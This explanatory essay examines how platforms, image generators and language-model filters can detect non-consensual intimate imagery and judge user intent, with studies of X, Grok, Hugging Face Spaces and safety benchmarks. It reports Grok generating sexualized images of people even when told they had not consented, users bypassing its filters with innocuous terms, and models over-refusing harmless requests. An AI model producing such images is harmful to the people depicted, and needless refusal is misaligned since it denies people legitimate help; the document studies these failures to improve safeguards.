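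Critics worry about what happens when the signed statement is false. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act lacks two safeguards against abuse that American copyright law includes in its similar notice system. Copyright law requires the sender to declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, and it lets the uploader send a counter-notice to have the material restored.

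The financial incentives also favour removal. A platform can be fined for leaving an image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes an image in good faith that turns out not to be NCII. Suppose a wrong removal costs the platform $50 in staff time and lost goodwill, and the FTC penalises one in 100 failures to act. The average penalty per failure would then be about $531. Under the cost rule, the platform would save money by removing any image with more than a 9% chance of being non-consensual, even if nine out of ten requests were false.

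These numbers are invented, and Miers wrote before enforcement began, so neither shows how many false requests platforms receive. A longer deadline would give platforms more time to investigate, but it would leave real victims exposed for longer. The extra time may not settle much, because if the uploader says the woman agreed and she says she did not, the platform may have no other evidence.

### An experiment with 50 reports on X

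Before the law took effect, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the legal basis of a report made a difference. The researchers generated nude images of five women who did not exist. They checked each face with facial-recognition software and several reverse-image searches to avoid depicting a real person by accident.

The researchers created ten accounts on X and posted all five images from each, making 50 posts. They reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and those from the other five as non-consensual nudity. In both kinds of report, they objected to the posting and asked for immediate removal. In the copyright reports they claimed to own the picture and added the legal wording that X required, while in the nudity reports they claimed to be the woman in it. They then monitored the posts for 21 days.

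| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images that X removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Posting accounts that X suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Street address and legal acknowledgement required | Yes | No |
| Official identity document required | No | Yes |

The slowest copyright removal took less than 25 hours, but X never responded to the nudity reports. In Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026), a University of Michigan article, lead author Qiwei Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies.

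The difference is too large to be chance, though the 25 reports in each group were not fully independent. X removed all the copies of a given woman's image within minutes of each other, which suggests that it handled them together and that the sample is closer to five decisions than to 25. The identity requirement may also have mattered, since the women were invented and had no genuine documents. X gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether real victims with valid documents would also have received no response.

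The copyright result also shows how easily a false claim can succeed when a platform is under legal pressure to act, although the experiment was not designed to study false claims. The people who signed those reports did not exist, and the researchers had picked their addresses and job titles at random. X still removed all 25 images and suspended the accounts that had posted them.

Copyright is a poor substitute for consent because it normally belongs to the person who took the photograph. A woman whose former partner posts an intimate image of her can use copyright law against him if she took the picture herself, but normally not if he took it. A copyright notice also requires personal details, and X passes the reporter's name and address on to the person who posted the image.

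Copyright reports often work slowly outside X. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that web hosts removed only 4% of reported URLs within 48 hours, and that smaller sites received the most reports about non-commercial NCII. A law with a short removal deadline may affect a large company such as X more than a small site with no staff or known owner.

The audit dates from 2024, so it cannot show how X handles requests under the new law. Li expects the law to help with the failure the audit found, but warns that platforms may also remove legitimate content. Under the law, survivors must still search for images, report them and start again when they appear on another site. Platforms must look for identical copies on their own services, which should help somewhat. In a preliminary test on X, reporting one copy had not led to the removal of another, even when the same account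 had posted both.

### Asking the uploader for proof

All of these methods leave an image online until someone objects or a file matches an earlier objection. Some adult sites instead require evidence from the uploader before they publish anything. American law has long required producers of sexually explicit material to keep copies of performers' identity documents, but those records are meant to prove age. In 2021 Mastercard introduced rules requiring banks to certify that the adult sites they serve document the age, identity and consent of the people shown.

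The uploader typically proves their own identity, then supplies an identity document and a signed release for everyone else in the video. The site can compare the faces in the documents with those on screen. In a comment to the Board on the Instagram case, Stacey Kelly-Maher noted that Ofcom recommends evidence of consent before upload as good practice. Once someone reports that an image shows a real person without their consent, the Integrity Institute would require the poster to prove that they are the person shown or that the person consented.

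The woman can now upload her photograph after showing her own passport. Her former partner would need her passport and her signature, which he probably doesn't have. The site can treat identical files differently because it has information about the uploader as well as the image.

On the invented site, suppose that 7,000 of the 9,800 consensual images come with acceptable records, and that 10 of the 200 non-consensual ones come with forged or coerced records. Requiring records would block 190 non-consensual images (95%), but also 2,800 consensual ones. If the site instead removed uncaptioned images at random until it had lost about 2,800 consensual ones, it would remove only 100 non-consensual ones. Records can be a much better signal of consent than anything in the picture, as long as abusers find them hard to obtain.

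The 2,800 missing images also matter because some people are willing to post an intimate picture but not to give a website their passport, especially if a data breach could connect their legal name to the picture. The requirement also suits a professional studio better than a social network where people post holiday photographs in swimwear. Meta would have to either ask for documents for an enormous number of pictures or first decide which ones were intimate enough to need them.

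Even a genuine signature does not prove free consent, because contracts rarely record fraud or coercion. In 2020 a judge in San Diego awarded almost $13 million to 22 women who had appeared in videos for the website GirlsDoPorn. They had signed contracts, but the producers had falsely told them that the videos would not appear online. A reviewer who compared the women's faces, documents and signatures would have found that everything matched.

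A release may also cover less than the uploader claims; it may permit filming but not publication, for example. A useful record would have to identify the video and the sites where it may appear.

A real woman can sign a release for an image of herself, but nobody can sign one for a synthetic image of an invented person. The site has to take the uploader's word that no such person exists, and an abuser who has made a deepfake of a private individual can falsely claim that she is invented too.

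A release records what someone agreed to on the day they signed it. The Integrity Institute argues that people should be able to withdraw consent later, but the release on file would not show that they had. Mastercard's rules also require sites to resolve complaints about non-consensual content within seven business days, so even a site with complete records relies on the people in its content to object.

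## What can an image generator check before it alters a picture of a person?

A company that runs an image generator has more information than a social network where the picture later appears, which may receive only the result. When someone asks for an edit, the company receives the original photograph and the written instruction, and it has the result before the user does. It can therefore establish that the original showed a clothed woman, that the result shows the same woman undressed, and that the user asked for this change.

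The original picture, the instruction and the result don't show whether the woman in it agreed to the edit. They can help the company judge whether she did, but only if it uses them. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI had all three for every edit that Grok made.

### What Grok's users could do

Grok's public account on X gained the ability to edit images in spring 2025. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on an investigation under Canadian privacy law, describes what followed. In July 2025, xAI introduced a new model that kept a person's face closer to the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the account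 would post the result in the same public thread.

xAI told the Commissioner that it already filtered both requests and results, for example with classifiers that looked for key words such as "child". According to the companies, users got past these safeguards with innocuous terms such as "paint" and "floss". Wording like that can defeat a filter that reads only the instruction. It does nothing to disguise the result, so a check on the finished picture could still have caught it.

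Neither xAI nor X asked the people in the photographs for consent. Both companies argued that users were responsible for what they generated. The Commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and earned money from it. The Commissioner accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general social network or an open chatbot, but reasoned that if the companies could not verify it, they should have prevented Grok from making sexualized deepfakes of anyone.

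### Two estimates of the scale

Two organisations counted the results separately. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports an analysis by *The New York Times*, which ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and had staff check a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, used AI-assisted analysis on a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's sample counts.

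| | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images that Grok made | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Who the count covers | Women | Women, men and children |
| Sexualized share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. The newspaper aimed for a conservative figure for women alone, while CCDH included everyone and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. In a third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43%, close to the newspaper's 41%, although the images came from a slightly earlier period.

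CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

The researchers behind all these figures classified images by what they showed, not by whether the person pictured had consented, so the totals would include a woman who asked Grok to put her in a bikini along with women whom strangers had targeted. Requests from people to alter their own pictures were probably a small minority, since few users in the exchanges that Fontana and colleagues examined claimed to be the person in the picture.

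Removing the images afterwards worked poorly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Even when X removed a post, the image stayed available to anyone with its direct URL. A check before publication would have avoided this problem.

### Did X's restrictions hold?

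On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Six days later, in an announcement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, X said the account would no longer allow "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying subscribers. The rule applied regardless of consent, so it also stopped a woman from using the account to edit her own holiday photograph in this way.

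On the public account, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire fell from over half to close to 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics findings cited by the Privacy Commissioner. Much of that fall came before X announced the broader rule on the 14th. xAI told the Commissioner that it had begun blocking sexualized deepfakes on the account on 8 January, the same day free users lost access, so the figures don't show how much each measure contributed. Conger and colleagues found that the account later ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

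xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended the same measures to Grok's private chatbot, app and website on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover the app or website.

Tests by Reuters journalists support the newspaper's account, or at least show that any new measures worked badly. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They told the chatbot that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

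| Dates of the test | Requests | Sexualized images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

With so few requests, the fall between the two rounds could easily be due to chance. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had described the person as vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests.

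The instructions stated that the person had not consented, and Grok usually produced the image anyway, so missing context cannot explain its results. The three competitors received the same evidence and refused. The reporters had photographed themselves and their colleagues for the test, and a system that knew this might have responded differently, but a company that receives an explicit statement of non-consent has good reason to act on it.

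The test gives much less evidence of how those competitors would treat a user who lies. An abuser who learns that "she didn't agree" leads to a refusal can leave it out, or write that the woman is a friend who wants the picture. The Reuters prompts also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results do not show how often Grok would have produced those.

Problems continued after January. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) summarises a *Wired* investigation that in June found dozens of sexualized images and videos from Grok's image tool, some of them photorealistic and of well-known women. Users had replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions. In the same month, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that xAI and X had added safeguards but had not shown that they worked. X had reported that violations involving Grok fell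 by about half, but had not given the total number.

In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports the states' claim that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. No court has ruled on it. If the claim is correct, much of the failure was a product decision rather than a limit of the available technology.

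### Comparing the face before and after

A check on the result needs to separate sexual pictures of real people from sexual pictures of nobody in particular. Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note that the non-profit AI Forensics published in August 2026, propose doing this with two existing kinds of software:

1. A face-recognition model such as ArcFace compares the face in the uploaded photograph with the face in the result.
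2. A second model scores the result for sexual content. It may look for exposed body parts, as the program NudeNet does, or assess the picture as a whole.
3. The system flags the edit if the faces are similar enough and the sexual score is high enough.

ArcFace turns each face into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person usually produce similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If *f* is the face model, *a* the original and *b* the result, the rule is to flag the edit when

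cos(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) ≥ *τ*_face and *s*_sex(*b*) ≥ *τ*_sex

As with any output classifier, setting either threshold means trading off missed cases against false alarms. A strict face threshold misses edits that slightly distort the woman's face but leave her recognisable to friends. A loose one flags strangers who resemble each other. Bouchaud and Faddoul call the choice of face threshold arbitrary. Better generators may make the choice easier, because preserving a face more faithfully widens the gap between edits of the same person and pictures of someone else, but it also makes the abuse more convincing.

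The proposal grew out of an experiment on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and run small online demonstrations of them called Spaces. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes how the group set up an image-editing Space and recorded what people asked for. Nothing on the Space advertised adult content. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, it received 1,081 submissions within a week and never generated a picture.

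Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, or about 790. Of those, 83% (around 655) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the photograph, and 95% targeted women. The figure for requests aimed at minors is 6.7% in the original report, which Engadget describes as a share of the sexual requests, and "up to 4.5%" of cases in the later technical note. The two figures probably use different totals.

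Bouchaud and Faddoul also report that 96% of the requests for NCII involved people who were not public figures. A filter that recognises only celebrities would have missed nearly all of these requests. The face comparison doesn't require anyone's name, because the user supplies the reference photograph.

These percentages describe one free Space during one week. People looking for an unmoderated undressing tool may try many such Spaces, and one person can submit many photographs, so the 73% figure does not measure how people use image editors in general. It shows how much demand an ordinary-looking, anonymous tool can attract. AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation on 3% of the Spaces it audited.

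### A kept likeness is not a missing consent

The face comparison shows that the sexual picture and the uploaded photograph are of the same person. Bouchaud and Faddoul treat this as the step that separates NCII from other explicit output, because AI-generated sexual content can be consensual. But people can consent to sexual pictures of themselves. If the woman from the earlier example uploads her own photograph and asks for a nude version, her face matches and the sexual score is high. Her former partner could upload the same file with the same instruction and get the same two scores. Both results belong in the synthetic row of Qiwei and colleagues' table, but in different columns.

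The check also can't distinguish a real person's face from an invented one. A user might upload an AI-generated portrait of an invented woman and ask for a nude version, and the faces would match just as well. Some harmful edits still get through because they meet only one of the two conditions.

| Edit | Face matches | Sexual result | Flagged | Violates someone's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man undresses a colleague's holiday photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
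| A woman makes a nude version of her own photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user undresses a portrait of an invented person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man removes a colleague's hijab | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A user names a film star and asks for a nude, with no photograph | Nothing to compare | Yes | No | Yes |

Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge the last gap and suggest filling it with celebrity recognition. They also warn that "sexualized" covers more than nudity. Some users of their Space wanted to add semen to a picture or put a dressed woman in a sexual pose. A detector of exposed body parts would miss both. Cropping out the face creates another gap, because a tattoo or birthmark can still identify the person.

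Originals that are already sexual can also cause false alarms. An adult performer who asks the generator to brighten a publicity photograph would meet both conditions, though the edit undresses nobody. A developer could reduce this error by also scoring the original and checking whether the edit raised the score. The instruction would help too, since the people who ask to "brighten this" are likely to differ from those who ask to "remove her clothes".

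The exchanges with Grok give a rough idea of how often the check would be wrong about consent. Suppose it had flagged all 1,526, and the 57 users who claimed to be the person shown were telling the truth. Even if half of the people in the other 1,469 pictures had agreed to the edit, which seems high for requests made in public threads, about 48% of the flagged edits would have been non-consensual. Refusing them all would be worthwhile if a miss were about 1.1 times as bad as a wrong refusal. On a private service where many people edit pictures of themselves, the non-consensual share could be much lower.

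Consent matters less when the purpose is to test a tool. An auditor can upload a volunteer's photograph, ask for a nude version and run the face comparison on the result. If both scores are high, the tool can undress people, whatever the volunteer agreed to. Bouchaud and Faddoul built an automated system for finding Spaces with this capability and had identified several by August 2026. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use Gradio, a framework that usually lets other programs send them requests, so an auditor could test most of them automatically. The results would give a hosting site evidence for removing a tool and would also be relevant to proposals to ban undressing tools outright.

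### Do editors look at the picture or the instruction?

Large developers already filter image edits, but they seem to rely mostly on the user's words. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested this with 660 images from 11 categories of risk, such as violence, hate and sexual content. Half of the images were safe and half unsafe, and half came from people and half from AI models. The researchers paired every image with the same nine instructions:

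- three neutral ones, such as improving the quality or adjusting the brightness
- three that reduce risk, such as blurring sensitive details
- three that ask the system to add or emphasise unsafe content

This produced 5,940 pairs, which they sent to four systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, and two setups of Alibaba's Qwen editor, one an online service and the other running on the researchers' own computers. Because the instructions never referred to a particular image, any difference in how a system treated safe and unsafe images had to come from the images.

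| | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when the instruction was unsafe | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Refused neutral edits of unsafe images | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Refused harmless edits in the main test | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| Refused harmless edits of ordinary photographs | 3.6% | 0.7% |

When the instruction was unsafe, the image made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe images and 12.7% on unsafe ones, and OpenAI's system allowed 18.5% and 18.3%. The filters may react to particular words. OpenAI's system refused every request that used one of the unsafe instructions but allowed a third of those that used another, although OpenAI's moderation service gave both instructions the same score.

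Making a neutral edit to an unsafe image is not always wrong, as Yang and colleagues point out. Brightening a violent news photograph doesn't create the violence. Refusing harmless edits is easier to criticise, because some of those edits would hide or blur something. When the image was unsafe, both systems refused about a fifth of requests to do this. Someone who wants to obscure the nudity in a picture before showing it to the police could be refused just like someone trying to spread it.

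Sexual images were the main exception to this reliance on text. The next table shows the share of edits that each system allowed, averaged over the nine instructions. Three of the nine were unsafe and the systems refused most of those, so they would allow only about two thirds of the edits even for a safe image.

| Category and system | Safe images | Unsafe images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, Gemini | 65.2% | 24.4% | 40.7 points |
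| Sexual, OpenAI | 60.4% | 14.8% | 45.6 points |
| Hate, OpenAI | 65.9% | 68.1% | −2.2 points |

Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the maturity of nudity detection, which companies have used for over a decade, and to the greater role of context in identifying hate. Nudity and a Nazi flag are both visible in a picture, but you can't tell from the flag alone whether it hangs in a museum or at a rally.

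How the researchers chose their images may have widened the gap. To get clear examples, they picked the unsafe images that OpenAI's moderation service scored highest in any category. The version they used scored images for sexual content, violence and self-harm but not for hate, so it could help them find the most explicit sexual images but not the most obviously hateful ones. The study also tested 2025 models and recorded only whether a system returned an edited image, not whether that image was harmful.

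The gap of 40 to 46 points is less reassuring than it looks for intimate-image abuse, because the typical source is a photograph of a clothed woman, which would count as a safe image. A filter that reacts to nudity in the original would let it through. The system would then have to detect the abuse from the instruction, which the user can disguise, or from the edited image. None of the nine instructions asked a system to undress a particular person, so the study does not measure how well these systems protect a person's likeness.

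A check that runs on a company's servers doesn't apply to someone who has downloaded the model. Qwen's online service blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images, but the same family of model refused nothing in any category when run on the researchers' own machines. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds a similar pattern in video. Sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a small number of models, including the Wan 2.x series, and people share variants of these through sites such as CivitAI.

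### Asking the person shown

A developer can avoid judging individual edits by refusing to use real people's likenesses unless those people have registered. OpenAI took roughly this approach when it launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, lists non-consensual use of a likeness among the new risks. At launch, OpenAI restricted all video uploads and uploads of pictures containing a photorealistic person.

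A user who wanted to appear in videos could opt in by recording a short clip of her face and voice in the app. OpenAI used the clip both to confirm that she was present and to capture her likeness. She then chose who could put her in a video, and she could later withdraw that permission. A former partner with hundreds of photographs of her couldn't easily opt her in, because he would need her to turn her head and speak to his phone.

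A registration gives the developer a statement from the person herself, linked to her face, so the system doesn't have to infer from a photograph whether she would object. A similar check could help the woman who wants to edit her own picture. The system would compare a live recording of the user with the uploaded photograph and allow the edit only if they matched. It would still refuse her request if her appearance had changed a great deal or the face model worked poorly on people like her.

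The live check can fail too. An attacker might feed a real-time deepfake to the camera, or a violent partner might force the person pictured to record the clip. Permission can also be too broad. Someone who lets friends put her in comic videos has not agreed to sexual ones, so the developer still needs content rules for registered people. As with a signed release, a record that she agreed to have a picture made does not show that she agreed to have it published.

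Requiring registration for everyone also blocks many harmless edits, such as restoring a photograph of a dead grandparent or removing a stranger from the background of a wedding picture. Companies that sell general photo editing therefore have reason to accept ordinary photographs of people and rely on filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card from April 2026, warns that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people without safeguards, and describes protections at several stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says the successor model keeps more of a picture's details when users change its setting or style. This helps someone editing a family portrait, but it also makes reliable filtering more important.

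Voice cloning raises the same question. A few seconds of speech can be enough to imitate someone, and the recording doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to be imitated. In 2025 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning services. Four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical check of the speaker's consent and only required the researchers to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made misuse harder.

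Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. This is better evidence than a ticked box, which records only a claim by the user the company is supposed to be checking. The recording at least appears to come from the person whose voice the service will copy, and software can compare it with the voice sample. The check is strongest when the service chooses a new sentence each time and requires the user to record it immediately, since an abuser is unlikely to have an old recording of the right words. But the abuser could clone the voice with a service that requires only a tick, then have the clone read the sentence. One company's consent check is therefore less useful when people can easily get a convincing copy elsewhere.

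## Does telling a language-model filter who is asking, and why, solve the problem?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a script that scans a network for weaknesses. The script contacts every address in a range, records which machines answer and what software they run, compares the versions with a public list of known flaws, and prints the machines that have security holes. The results can help a company's tester decide what to patch first or an intruder decide where to break in.

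Both people need the same working script, so the answer is the same for both, and nothing in it shows whether the network's owner has given permission. Even a perfect prediction of what the script will do wouldn't help, since it does the same thing in both cases.

A request to a chatbot, unlike an uploaded photograph, can come with an explanation. The user can write that they are testing their employer's network, and the developer may have a profile of the user or earlier conversations. A filter can read all of this along with the answer, but this helps only if the information is true and the filter acts on it.

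### Separate labels for intent and content

Most filters give a conversation one label for each category of harm. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), a paper from Cisco, proposes two. The intent label records an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The content label records harmful material anywhere in the conversation, whoever introduced it. A language model reads the whole conversation and answers yes or no for each label.

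| Intent | Content | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Someone tried to get harmful help and the model refused |
| No | Yes | A harmless request brought up harmful material, for example from a retrieved document |
| Yes | Yes | The safeguards failed, if the system supplied the material |
| No | No | An ordinary conversation, including a safe discussion of a sensitive subject |

A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. A request to summarize a public forum thread shows no such intent, but the summary may repeat abuse from the thread. With separate labels for the user's intent and the chatbot's output, a consumer chatbot could block harmful content and ignore failed attempts, while a company could log the attempts so that its security staff can investigate repeat offenders.

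The model assigns labels by following a long written definition of each category. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long. To test these definitions, Berlin and Swanda had six models label conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the long one. With the short definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in roughly 23 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long one, they disagreed in 0.4 per 1,000, a 57-fold reduction and the largest improvement. For intent to commit non-violent crime, disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Opus fell from about 10 to 1.6 per 1,000. These figures are imprecise because harmful conversations are rare, and the harassment sample contained as few as 16.

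Consistent labels can still be wrong about the user. The long definitions exclude dual-use security questions, so the models should all put a plain request for a network scanner in the bottom row of the table, even if the request comes from an intruder.

Even with the long definitions, the three leading models still disagreed with each other 191 times. Berlin and Swanda read a random selection of these cases and found most of them ambiguous. Each model had cited a different, real provision of the definition. A person could settle the case only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of the user. More detailed rules could set that level of suspicion for every model, but they would not show whether a particular user deserved it.

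### Making the classifier state the intent first

A classifier can also learn to write down what the user wants before it decides whether the request is harmful, as several did in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026). These classifiers judge the user's request, not the model's answer.

The researchers selected 1,275 difficult prompts, each of which an earlier classifier had given a 35% to 65% probability of harm. For each prompt, human annotators wrote one sentence about the user's goal and rated the request on a four-point scale. The researchers then reduced these ratings to safe or harmful.

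The best classifier started from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, and learned by trial and error. For each prompt, it made 16 attempts, each with reasoning, a stated intent and a label. An attempt with the wrong label earned no reward. If the label was right, the reward depended on whether a second model judged that the stated intent agreed with the annotator's sentence. The table gives the average F1 score for harmful requests on five outside benchmarks.

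| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.4, with no special training | 0.815 |
| Llama, rewarded for the right label | 0.818 |
| Llama, rewarded for the right label and a faithful intent | 0.836 |

Both trained versions had to state an intent, so the last two rows differ only in whether stating the correct intent earned a reward. The reward raised the score by 0.018, though the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The gain is modest, but it put a small model ahead of a much larger one.

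Some of the corrected errors show why stating the intent helps. In several cases, a simpler version of the classifier correctly described a harmless goal but still labelled the request harmful, apparently because the prompt contained alarming words. The better version wrote nearly the same description and gave the right label. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it recognises that a text quotes hate speech but flags it anyway. In both cases the classifier already has the information it needs, so better training can help.

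Training can't supply an intent that the text doesn't reveal. The annotators inferred each goal from the prompt, without asking the person who wrote it. Two annotators labelling the same prompt as safe or harmful had an agreement of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If annotators mistake an intruder's request for routine testing, the classifier learns to make the same mistake, and a benchmark labelled in the same way will count it as correct. Around 30% of the simpler version's errors persisted under all three improved methods that Ferrao and colleagues compared, including errors on dual-use requests.

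### What happens when a test supplies the context?

Some benchmarks avoid this guesswork by describing the user or the situation to the model. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking questions with two contexts, which give details such as who is asking and why. Answering would be safe in one context and unsafe in the other. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context strongly affected their judgements. Because the researchers wrote the contexts to make a difference, this shows that context can matter but not how often it does. In studies of comments from real online conversations, context changed 5% to 13% of the labels.

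According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, seven language models agreed with the human majority on 78% to 89% of the combinations, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing best and GPT-4o worst. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models notably disagreed with people in the safe contexts, where the models tended to refuse although people thought an answer was fine.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite error. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, pairs ordinary requests with 157 user profiles, most of them medical conditions or criminal records. An order for beer is routine for most adults but risky for someone with alcohol use disorder. A question about the fastest way to start a fire is more worrying if the user has a conviction for arson. The model receives the profile along with the request and should refuse if answering that user would be dangerous.

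The 18 models refused only 18.6% of the 1,507 requests that they should have refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the requests from users with harmless profiles. The three Llama Guard models, which Meta built to detect harmful content, flagged only 4% to 6%, probably because they check for harmful topics and ordering beer is not a harmful topic.

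When In and colleagues told 15 of the models to list what they should avoid for the particular user before responding, the average refusal rate rose from 21.3% to 28.0%. The rate at which they helped users with harmless profiles fell by about two percentage points. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

CASE-Bench uses questions that look harmful but are sometimes acceptable in context, while U-SafeBench uses requests that look harmless but are risky given the user's profile. The two benchmarks are compatible because in both, the models seem to rely too heavily on how the request looks by itself.

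The U-SafeBench standard is also debatable because it counts only a refusal as safe, so a model that answered with a suitable warning would fail. Someone with an old arson conviction may just want to light a campfire, and refusing everyone with that record would deny help to many people because of a risk that few of them pose.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, scored the advice itself rather than whether a model answered or refused. They put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, such as someone with heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

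Without a user profile, o3 rated the answers about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, it rated them between 5 and 6. A filter that receives only the answer therefore rates it for an average person and misses the risk to the people most likely to be hurt.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. With five facts, the ratings of answers to highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a one-point gap remained between the ratings with and without the full profile. For the health questions, the five facts that users thought they would mention were almost the same five that professionals considered most relevant, so a poor choice of facts doesn't explain the gap. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's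 ratings against those of experts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Context can also explain the words in a request. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, tested 13 models as judges of whether a request is safe. One set of 194 English prompts used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which were probably missing from the training data of many of the judges. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. On prompts in four other languages, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because the judges could already interpret those terms.

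The judges were much worse at following a new definition of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Leaving out the standard definition hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had been applying a standard learned in training.

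The judges could follow instructions in other settings, and most applied even an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. A developer who writes "network scans are acceptable if the user is authorised" into a filter's policy should therefore test whether the filter follows that rule.

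This does not necessarily contradict the Cisco study, in which detailed definitions made models much more consistent. Berlin and Swanda mostly used their definitions to settle unclear cases, which is easier for a model than reversing a judgement it learned in training.

### Why a stated reason may prove nothing

In U-SafeBench and *Safe for Whom?*, the user profiles are true by design. As In and colleagues acknowledge, U-SafeBench also assumes the model already has the user's profile, and they suggest inferring one from earlier conversations when it doesn't. Outside a benchmark, the filter often has only what users say about themselves.

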